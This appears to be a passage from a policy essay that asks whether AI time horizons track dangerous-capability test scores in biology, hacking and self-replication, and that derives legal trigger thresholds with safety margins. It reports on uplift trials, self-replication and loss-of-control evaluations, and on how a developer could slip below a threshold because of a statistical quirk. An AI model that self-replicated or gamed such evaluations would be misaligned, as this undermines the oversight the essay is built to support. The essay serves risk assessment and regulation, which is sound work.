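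Rodriguez and colleagues focused on assembling DNA, the one task that the AI group didn't complete more often than the internet group. Before the practical work, participants had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly but only 12 completed the task, so hand skills looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several components and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right components and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

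If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It still suggests that better advice could have helped considerably, even if the participants' hand skills had stayed the same. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

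Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. One result of the trial supports them. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The low completion rate for the three tasks together is evidence against their view, because basic skills may be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine.

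No comparable trial of late-2026 models has reported results. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small test by the company Reflection, in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either its model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Those using Beam scored lower. This is some evidence that releasing Beam would add little to the help already available, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

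A co-author of the 2025 trial, writing for METR, thinks such trials should take place about twice a year. That trial cost $1.9 million and required dedicated work from four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Even with two trials a year, horizons would roughly triple between one trial and the next if they double every 3.6 months. Companies that wait for a trial to show a danger before developing safeguards are therefore likely to be late.

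### Laboratories run by agents

The case for using horizons in biology is stronger if agents take over the person's part of the work. An agent that ran a laboratory for weeks would have to plan experiments, remember what had failed and adjust later steps, which is the kind of connected work a horizon is meant to measure. An agent could also manage a novice's project without touching any equipment. It could follow the work from start to finish, notice an early mistake and tell the person what to do next without waiting for questions. Since novices used AI badly in the studies above, this might increase the danger more than better answers would.

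General-purpose models are already gaining some of the necessary skills. OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a harmless cloning procedure over several rounds of real experiments, using each round's results to plan the next. OpenAI also tests whether its models can develop new methods in computational biology. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of one such test, EUREKA-Bench, in which a model has to write a method for predicting properties such as a protein's stability. OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately.

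Some biological work is software work, and for these tasks a time horizon should be a reasonable guide to what an AI can do. In one of SecureBio's tests, an agent has to rebuild a published AI tool for biology from the scientific papers about it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 78% to 107% across the tasks, sometimes outperforming the published tool. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have also beaten the median expert at laboratory automation tasks.

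The closest thing to a long-horizon test in biology is a simulation that Turner describes in the post on GPT-6.2, made by the company Sequitur Research. The model had to design an experiment on harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. In a real laboratory, the work would take several weeks. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so strong performance would be more relevant to a state program or a professional laboratory than to a novice working alone.

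A real laboratory run by AI agents still depends on people. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turns plain-language requests into DNA experiments. The demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its chemicals, fixed some equipment failures and helped interpret results. But the person requesting an experiment doesn't have to supply this expertise, so a laboratory with skilled staff could still make dangerous work easier for an unskilled customer.

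Even in an automated laboratory, an experiment can last longer than the time horizon a model needs to run it. If an experiment runs for three weeks but takes a skilled scientist only 15 hours of work, METR's method would count it as a 15-hour task. A model in the workday band might then manage it, if it could handle the physical steps and resume correctly after each wait.

Researchers could test whether time horizon matters for laboratory work by timing experts on harmless projects of different lengths, then giving the same projects to agents in a real automated laboratory and recording every human intervention. The horizon would be useful if agents failed more often on longer projects and if models with longer software horizons could manage longer experiments. It would not be useful if agents mostly failed because they misread an image or mishandled a sample, regardless of the project's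 length. Agents do struggle with everyday laboratory images and data, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that test how agents interpret them.

Testing the effect on advice would require another trial with people, in which each novice could work with one of two AIs that had similar virology scores but very different horizons. If the AI with the longer horizon helped novices more, that would be a reason to include horizons in biological risk assessments even when people do all the laboratory work. METR's co-author notes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there. But so few people completed the 2025 tasks that the new trial would need many more participants or a finer measure of success, such as the number of steps each person completed.

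### Chemical weapons and attacks on infrastructure

There is less evidence on chemical weapons. OpenAI rates biology and chemistry together, so it treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in both, but all five tests it describes for that rating are about biology. AISI tests how well models write laboratory protocols in both fields, but it compares them with PhD-level experts instead of measuring task length. Chemical weapons also require materials and practical skill, so a software time horizon probably has much the same limits as a measure of chemical risk. The relative importance of these requirements could differ from biology, so a result for biology may not apply to chemistry.

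Time horizons are more relevant to attacks on infrastructure such as power and water systems, because these attacks can begin with an ordinary computer intrusion. Evidence from cyber ranges applies to that stage. Causing physical damage afterwards may require detailed knowledge of particular equipment, and an attacker may have no safe way to practice on it. Intruders can also keep access to infrastructure for years without disrupting it, as the Volt Typhoon case shows. A cyber horizon is therefore better evidence that an agent could get into such a system than that it could cause a blackout.

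## Whether horizons track scores on dangerous-capability tests

Testing a model separately for every hazard is slow and expensive. If time horizons tracked scores on dangerous-capability tests, a regulator could estimate from a model's horizon how it would do on tests of hacking, virology or self-replication. The usual evidence for such a link is a correlation across models. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises. The square of the correlation, R², is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.

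Time horizons correlate strongly with many other measures, but so does almost anything else that has grown since 2019. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so measures of ability rise together. Time horizons and hacking scores can correlate at 0.9 even if, among models released in the same month, those with longer horizons don't tend to score higher on hacking.

Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields. Rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations, and uses METR's horizons as its example. Those horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models released that far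 apart in the same order.

### A worked example with eight models

Public data allow a small check. The hacking scores below come from *Cyber-offense* and the virology scores from *Biological weapons development*, both pages on TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous-capability tests. The horizons come from METR's original task suite, which covers more of these models than the January 2026 suite.

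| Model | Release | Horizon (minutes) | Cybench | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 13% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 20% | 31% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 75 | 35% | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 38% | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 114 | 38% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 | 55% | 40% |
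| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | | 48% |

METR has also measured other models that took these tests, such as o4-mini. The table is limited to models whose horizons METR listed when it compared its old and new suites in January 2026, which leaves six for each test. Write H for the logarithm of the horizon, S for the test score and T for the release date. To remove the trend, fit a straight line of H against T and another of S against T, then correlate what is left over. The result is called a partial correlation, and it can be calculated directly from the three ordinary ones:

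r(H,S without T) = (r(H,S) − r(H,T) · r(S,T)) / √((1 − r(H,T)²) · (1 − r(S,T)²))

| Correlation | Cybench | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon and score | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Horizon and release date | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Score and release date | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Horizon and score, trend removed | −0.82 | 0.75 |

Before correcting for release date, scores for both hazards seem to follow the horizon closely. For Cybench, though, the shared trend over time would by itself produce a correlation of 0.89 (0.99 × 0.90), more than the 0.83 in the data. With that trend removed, the correlation becomes negative. Given its release date, Sonnet 4.5 did better at hacking than expected but had a slightly shorter horizon than expected, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse at hacking than expected but had a longer horizon.

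Six models are too few to establish that time horizons, which are based largely on software tasks, correlate positively with virology scores or negatively with hacking scores. It would be odd if both were true. The 95% intervals for the corrected figures are roughly −0.99 to 0.23 for Cybench and −0.38 to 0.98 for virology. A single measurement can also change the results substantially. When METR reran Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with different testing software, its horizon was 164 minutes instead of 122, and using that figure changes the Cybench result from −0.82 to −0.44. The test scores are just as sensitive to the setup. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of Cybench in the original study and 20% on Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard*, which uses a different agent.

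So the correlations of 0.83 and 0.96 provide almost no evidence that horizons track these hazards. For hacking, a model's release date predicted its score better than its horizon did.

The same comparison isn't possible for replication. TakeoverBench's *Benchmarks* lists a best RepliBench score of 68%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and shows no update in 13 months. The three models with METR horizons in Palisade Research's copying tests rank in the same order by horizon and by test result, but three models released at different times would probably do so anyway.

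### Epoch's index and METR's horizons

Much more data exist on how horizons relate to general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale even when no two models have taken all the same tests. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

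Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with METR horizons to fit a line from a capability score, which combines many tests, to the logarithm of the horizon. On the remaining models, the line's predictions had an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks generally did worse. Of the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, and for a few, including the coding test SWE-bench Verified, it was negative, meaning that guessing the average would have been more accurate. Combining many tests evidently removes a lot of noise. But they chose the test models at random, so both groups shared the same trend over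 time, which helped the prediction.

Even with a high R², the errors for single models can be large. The fitted line is:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, this formula gives a horizon of 181 minutes, and METR originally measured 138. For Claude Opus 4, with a capability of 2.26, it gives 43 minutes, and METR measured 86.

Predicting the horizon of a model that METR hasn't measured yet is a harder test. According to Aigazine, Epoch used its index in December 2025 to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from a fit with an R² of 0.92. METR's first measurement was 4.8 hours, almost twice the prediction. The prediction was within METR's very wide interval of 1.8 to 21 hours, so noise in METR's measurement could explain part of the miss.

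A statistician who has worked with METR and Epoch tried again with Anthropic's own version of the index. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the fit to a handful of Anthropic models had an R² above 0.99, and the forecast for Claude Mythos Preview was 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR could not measure the 50% horizon, and measured the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* gives the plausible explanation that METR had tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's index score was for the stronger version it released in April. The forecast was also unstable despite the close fit, and the same post cut it to 33.8 hours at 50% because Anthropic had recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25.

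Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability on METR's tasks without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's horizons. A horizon may therefore be close to a general ability score. If so, expressing ability in hours makes it easier to understand but adds little information about which hazards a model poses.

### Similar growth at very different levels

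Correlation also doesn't measure the difference in level between two series. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which drew on nine existing benchmarks, found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software but doubled about as fast. Two such series could correlate almost perfectly while one stayed two years behind the other. Inferring one from the other requires knowing the gap, and the only way to learn it is to run the second test.

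Horizons also grew at different rates, doubling about every 3 months on practice papers for a school mathematics competition and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. At those rates, they would double about 20 times in five years on the competition papers and about three times for the self-driving software.

In some fields, the time a task takes humans barely predicted whether models would succeed. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR left out benchmarks on which, for most models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%, because a horizon would mean little on those benchmarks. METR listed two dangerous-capability tests, CVE-Bench for hacking and ProtocolQA for laboratory protocols, only as possible future work.

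*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a way to fill such gaps without paying experts. It estimates how hard each task is from the models' results, then converts difficulty to human time using tasks that people have already done. This could give a rough horizon for a hazard test, but it can't show that the horizon is meaningful for that test, because the conversion assumes a link between difficulty and human time that is itself in doubt.

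### Hazard tests and general ability

*Safetywashing* (2024), the best-known study of whether safety tests measure anything separate from general ability, reduced each model's benchmark results to one capability score and compared it with results on many safety tests. About half of the tests largely tracked general capability, a warning that still applies even though the study is old. Scores on tests of weaponization risk, where higher meant safer, had a significant negative correlation with capability, so more capable models tended to know more of what a weapon-maker might want to know. This supports the idea that hazardous knowledge rises with general ability, but it is weaker evidence about hazardous action, and the models of the time had horizons of minutes.

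A more recent study shows how much the choice of hazard measure matters. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted persistent attempts to get dangerous answers, and how usable those answers were when it gave them. The correlations between these three measures were only 0.33 to 0.56. Knowledge rose within every model family over 41 months of releases. Resistance rose in only some families, and the usability of the answers stayed within an 8.6-point range on a 100-point scale.

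A horizon that rose steadily over those 41 months would therefore correlate with the first measure but not necessarily with the other two. No single number could match all three, since they don't match one another. Jin and colleagues deliberately left out long autonomous tasks, so their study doesn't test horizons directly. They also used an AI judge that gave scores about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did, though it mostly ranked answers in the same order.

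*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) states that most consequential autonomous actions depend on long, multi-step reasoning. But it measures long software tasks, self-replication and cyber skill separately.

### One general ability or many trained skills

Whether the pattern will hold depends on why models improve at many tasks together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one underlying dimension accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Epoch's post gives two explanations that fit such results equally well. In a "deep" world, a single ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves this ability improves performance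 on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and they rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one.

In the deep world, horizons would be a fairly safe stand-in for hazards, but in the contingent world the correlation would last only as long as developers kept the same priorities. Epoch found a second, weaker dimension on which high-scoring models are relatively better at agent tasks than at vision and mathematics. The models highest on it were all from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents. Epoch considers this a bit of evidence for the contingent world. It is also a reason for caution about horizons, because the skill that Anthropic seems to have trained hardest is the one METR measures.

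A model trained heavily on biology and little on software would score higher on tests of dangerous biology capabilities than its time horizon would suggest, and a horizon-based rule would miss it. A general index has the same weakness. Epoch AI notes that highly specialized models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own domain.

Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index (90% interval 3 to 13 months), which may be an example of a jump in one field. GPT-5.5 is three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Nobody can tell whether their horizons jumped by as much, because METR has published no horizon for GPT-5.5 and couldn't measure one for Mythos Preview. Comparing the cyber index with the general one wouldn't answer this either. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every specialized index to rise at the general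 pace, which makes the indices agree over the long run.

### Saturated tests and refusals

A test can no longer track growing horizons once models reach its maximum score. On the subset of *Cybench* that Anthropic uses, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%. Horizons kept growing over that period, but the *Cybench* score could not rise after Opus 4.6. Near the maximum, small differences in score can hide large differences between models. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), the top nine models in early November were within six points of one another. GPT-6 Luna scored 76%, two points behind GPT-6 Sol, at about a tenth of the cost.

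*A benchmark is a sensor* gives rough estimates of how much less precisely a test measures ability when scores are near 100%. In its simple model, a score of 50% on a hard mathematics test locates a model on Epoch's index to within 0.75 points, and a score of 95% to within 4 points. According to Epoch, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the implied horizon is uncertain by about 11% either way at a score of 50%, and by a factor of 1.7 either way at 95%.

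Refusals lower a model's score without making it less capable. If the replication runs that GPT-5.4 refused were counted as failures, its success rate would fall from 33% to about 15%. Some refusals come from the provider's filters rather than the model, and Jin and colleagues found that such filters silently dropped up to 78.6% of responses. Developers can get around this by testing "helpful-only" versions, which they haven't trained to refuse, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records which companies do so. Comparing one model's helpful-only score with another's ordinary score would weaken the correlation between time horizons and test scores for reasons unrelated to ability.

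### Horizons as a screen and as a replacement

Evaluators could use time horizons to choose which models to test for each hazard, or they could use them in place of those tests to judge which models are hazardous. Either use could miss a dangerous model. If a safe model is wrongly flagged, the first use leads to some unnecessary testing, while the second leads to restrictions on that model.

Under simple assumptions, we can calculate how strong a correlation each use needs. Suppose that the hazardous models are the tenth of new models that score highest on some hazard test, and that log horizons and test scores follow a joint normal distribution. The screen selects the half of models with the longest horizons for testing, and the replacement classifies the tenth with the longest horizons as hazardous.

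| Correlation among new models | Hazardous models the screen misses | Hazardous models the replacement misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 31% |
| 0.99 | almost none | 10% |

Using time horizons to screen models, with a generous cutoff, works tolerably if their correlation with dangerous-capability scores is 0.7 and well if it is 0.9. Using them to replace the tests works poorly even at 0.9, because it misses nearly a third of the hazardous models, and nearly a third of the models it flags are harmless. These figures are probably optimistic, because a model trained for one dangerous field would be further from the usual relationship between horizons and scores than a bell curve allows.

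A regulator has to choose between models released around the same time, so the relevant correlation is the one among those models. Nobody has measured it well for any hazard. The corrected figures of −0.82 and 0.75 above are too uncertain to use, and Epoch's median correlation of 0.68 between fields still includes the time trend. If the true value is around 0.5, testing only the half of models with the longest horizons would miss one in six hazardous models.

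A screen also has to be better than the alternatives. If a horizon mostly reflects how new a model is, a rule to test every new frontier model would catch as much and wouldn't require measuring horizons. METR says an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't measure every notable model. METR's estimates can also depend on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where most of the frontier progress of 2025 took place.

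Companies already screen models with short tests in the relevant field. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes firms setting a point at which a model's cyber skills may call for further assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan, which starts with public benchmarks such as Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology, then lists more demanding evaluations. A short biology test could identify a specialized biology model that a time horizon would miss.

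The horizon is therefore most useful in screening as an additional reason to test. A long horizon should lead to specific tests even if the short tests look reassuring, since short questions reveal little about whether an agent can carry out a series of connected steps. Models with short horizons should still undergo the specific tests. The cutoff would also have to differ by hazard. A cutoff of one workday would have skipped Claude Opus 4, which had a horizon of well under two hours when Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards against biological misuse.

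## Safety margins between a legal trigger and the hazardous level

If a time horizon of a month (167 hours) is hazardous, a law that first applies at that level applies too late. By the time a regulator sees the measurement, the developer probably has a stronger model, and the safeguards the law requires may take months to build. The trigger, the measured horizon at which the law begins to apply, therefore has to be lower than the hazardous level, and the gap between them is the safety margin.

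### What the margin has to cover

Part of the margin covers measurement error, and most of the rest covers delays. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and publication can take much longer. METR added Google's Gemini 3 Pro to its chart on February 3, 2026, eleven weeks after the model's release. In May, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without measurements.

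Companies also use models internally before releasing them. METR allowed 60 days for this in its November 2025 projection for OpenAI. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they become about one and a half times as long in 60 days.

Better tools can raise a model's horizon after the test without any change to the model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's agent software. In a preliminary comparison on slightly different tasks, METR put it at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software. Testing only with Codex would have underestimated the model's horizon by a factor of almost three.

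Safeguards also take time to build, especially protection against theft, so a company has to start on them before its model becomes dangerous. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, notes in the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that people disagree about whether a company can keep a determined state from stealing its models at all.

### Deriving the trigger

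Suppose a regulator measures a horizon of M hours. If the true horizon could be up to k times as long, it is at most k · M. Over a delay of L months, with horizons doubling every d months, the developer's best model reaches at most k · M · 2^(L/d). This must not exceed the hazardous horizon, H. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the highest acceptable trigger:

trigger = H / (k · 2^(L/d))

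If a danger begins at a time horizon of 167 hours, the trigger has to be lower to allow for an error factor of 2.3 and a delay of six months. The delay might consist of two months for unreleased models, one for testing and publication, and three for building safeguards, though the last figure is a guess. Horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months at the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026. The trigger is therefore 167 / (2.3 × 3.2), or about 23 hours.

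The table shows how the trigger changes with the delay and the doubling time. The first and third doubling times are the ends of METR's 95% interval, and seven months is the long-run average.

| Delay | Doubling every 2.1 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 4.9 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27 hours | 41 hours | 47 hours | 54 hours |
| 6 months | 10 hours | 23 hours | 31 hours | 40 hours |
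| 12 months | 1.4 hours | 7 hours | 13 hours | 22 hours |

The best models probably passed a time horizon of 23 hours between May and August 2026, judging by the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. A lawmaker who thinks the month band is dangerous and accepts the other assumptions should already have a rule in force.

At the current pace of progress, the part of the margin that allows for a measurement error factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months. If the measurement turns out to be exactly right, the rule therefore takes effect about ten months before AI reaches the hazardous level, instead of six.

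Shortening the delay allows a higher trigger. If developers had to measure their models before using them internally, the delay would no longer include the two months for unreleased models, and the trigger would rise from 23 hours to 34. The trigger also has to allow for gains from better tools, so it would have to be half as high if new tools could double a model's horizon after the test.

### How large the error factor should be

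The figure of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis. It is the factor by which horizons would shift if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people's times on the same task. In a March 2026 note on its modeling choices, METR estimated similar typical errors, about a factor of 2.2 for one person's time and 2.9 for an expert's guess.

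Errors that vary randomly from task to task mostly cancel out, so including them widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. The factor of 2.3 is meant to cover an error in the same direction on every task, which would not cancel out. It is fairly cautious, because an error that large would require METR's whole pool of contractors to differ from the norm as much as a typical individual does.

For a safety rule, the worrying error is measuring a horizon as shorter than it really is. ErnestScribbler found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Most of the other corrections lower them. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves reduces recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, and that removing noise from the task lengths might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%. If failed attempts were the only concern, an error factor of 1.5 would be enough,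 and the trigger would be 35 hours.

But this leaves out the error from having too few tasks, which METR considers the most important source of uncertainty. On METR's January 2026 suite, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 also happened to be 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times on the original suite, according to METR. Two independent errors of 2.3 combine to a factor of about 3.2, which lowers the trigger to 16 hours. For Opus 4.6, which was close to the limit of the suite, the top of the interval was 5.5 times the estimate, and that factor alone would lower the trigger to just under 10 hours. Spending more on long test tasks would reduce this error, so regulators could set a higher trigger that covers fewer models.

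The trigger also has to be within the range the test can measure. In spring 2026, METR's suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could have shown convincingly that a model had passed 23 hours. A rule written then would have had to either set the trigger at 16 hours or less, or treat any model that exceeded the test's range as having passed the trigger.

A law would also need to specify the statistical method, because METR's usual one can give a model a shorter time horizon when its performance improves. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Using the 80% horizon as the trigger wouldn't solve the problem, since METR points out that improving on the hardest tasks can lower it. A developer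 could therefore move its model below a legal threshold by improving it. Fitting one common slope to all models largely avoids this.

### A doubling time that keeps changing

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen repeatedly. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 estimate is about 110 days.

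A law that relied on the 2024 growth rate, with the same hazardous level and a six-month delay, would have set its trigger at 37 hours. Horizons now grow as much in three and a half months as they did in six months in 2024, so the law would leave only three and a half months to prepare. A safer law would fix the hazardous level, the error factor and the delay, and have an agency recalculate the trigger whenever the growth rate changes.

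The agency's forecasts would often be wrong, judging by the record of people close to the data. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. In March, when she was working at METR, she guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours in November suggests that her first forecast was too low and her second may have been too high.

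Growth could also speed up during the delay. The 3.6-month figure presumably already reflects some of the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic. If horizons began doubling twice as fast, every 1.8 months, the trigger would have to fall from 23 hours to about 7. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement by AI less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks could appear. With full self-improvement, the doubling time would not stay constant. Past data can't settle whether growth will speed up. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable growth curves fit METR's results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

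### How METR's 2025 projection turned out

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a real margin to compare with the formula's. Its worst case for OpenAI's models by April 2026 was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and its ceiling of 20 hours was 7.4 times the measured horizon. For a six-month delay and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula gives almost the same margin, 7.3 times.

OpenAI's measured models stayed well within METR's projection. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts GPT-5.2's time horizon at about 5.9 hours, second only to Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and less than half the projected worst case. But the projection covered all of OpenAI's models, including unreleased ones, and nobody has published horizons for those. METR's chart also had no measurement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's new model that spring.

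The time horizons of Anthropic's models grew faster. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, though METR first estimated 14.5 hours, which was above OpenAI's worst case. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview measured at least 16 hours in March, a month before the date of the projection.

| | 50% horizon | Compared with the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | about 5.9 hours | 44% |
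| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | about 12 hours | 89% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | at least 16 hours | at least 119% |

METR based its projection on OpenAI's past growth and made no claim about other companies, so Mythos Preview's result doesn't mean the forecast failed. METR also changed its tasks in January 2026, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the same correction applies to the projection, the worst case becomes about 21 hours. We can't tell whether Mythos Preview exceeded that, because 16 hours was close to the longest horizon METR could measure.

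A law, however, covers every developer, including the fastest. If a regulator in November 2025 had used OpenAI's projection as an industry-wide limit, Anthropic would have used up most or all of the margin within five months. A legal margin should therefore start from the best model at any company and use the growth rate of the leading models rather than one developer's.

### Margins in company rules

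Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined its safety margin in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The company had to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It also aimed to set its warning levels so that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model tested just below the warning level and its effective compute then grew fourfold before the next test, it would still have needed about 1.5 times more to become dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the interval to six months. It has since replaced that policy.

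If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes a little over nine months. This is close to the ten months that the formula gives for a hazardous level of 167 hours. Compute has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas it can measure a time horizon only once it has a model to test. But the same amount of compute can produce models with very different abilities, so a compute rule is better for deciding when to test than for deciding which models are dangerous.

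Anthropic's newer threshold for accelerating research also applies when the pace is about to double, which gives it a margin defined in words rather than numbers. The company can therefore act before the measurement is certain, but people can disagree about when the rule applies. OpenAI's late indicator for the Critical level has the opposite problem because it counts only after the faster pace has lasted several months.

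### What it costs to be early or late

An early trigger imposes duties on developers whose systems may be harmless. The burden would be heaviest for small companies. Painter says some frontier developers have fewer than 30 employees, and a person at one of them described having to stop all research and move all staff onto security to meet the stricter requirements.

Early triggers can also make a rule less credible. According to Painter, rules of the form "if a model can do this, then the developer must do that" avoid arguments about how soon AI will become dangerous. Skeptics needn't object, because if they are right, the rule never applies. A safety margin reduces this advantage, because the rule then applies to models that everyone agrees are not yet dangerous. If it applies for years and nothing happens, lawmakers may repeal it or developers may stop taking it seriously.

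Naam (2026) offers some support for this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam argues that the gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work is growing, citing the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, a fixed trigger will be reached further and further ahead of any danger that depends on messy, real-world work.

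The harm from a late trigger is harder to reverse than the harm from an early one. A company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them, or any model's weights once they have been stolen. If AI is speeding up its own development, a company that starts work on safeguards late also has less time to catch up.

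Lawmakers can make this trade-off explicit. If each month of being late is r times as bad as each month of being early, the trigger that minimizes the expected harm has a 1 / (1 + r) chance of being late. Suppose also that measurement error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.3.

| How much worse a month late is than a month early | Accepted chance of being late | Error factor | Trigger for a 167-hour danger |
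|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 1 | 53 hours |
| 10 times worse | 9% | 3 | 17 hours |
| 100 times worse | 1% | 7 | 7.5 hours |

The error factor of 2.3 corresponds to treating a late trigger as about five times worse than an early one. That ratio may be reasonable for a closed model whose developer can still restrict it, but it seems too low for the release of open weights that could help cause a catastrophe. A law could therefore set a lower trigger for publishing weights than for running a model internally. It could also make the first duties light, such as extra testing, so that triggering too early does less harm.

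### When nobody knows the hazardous level

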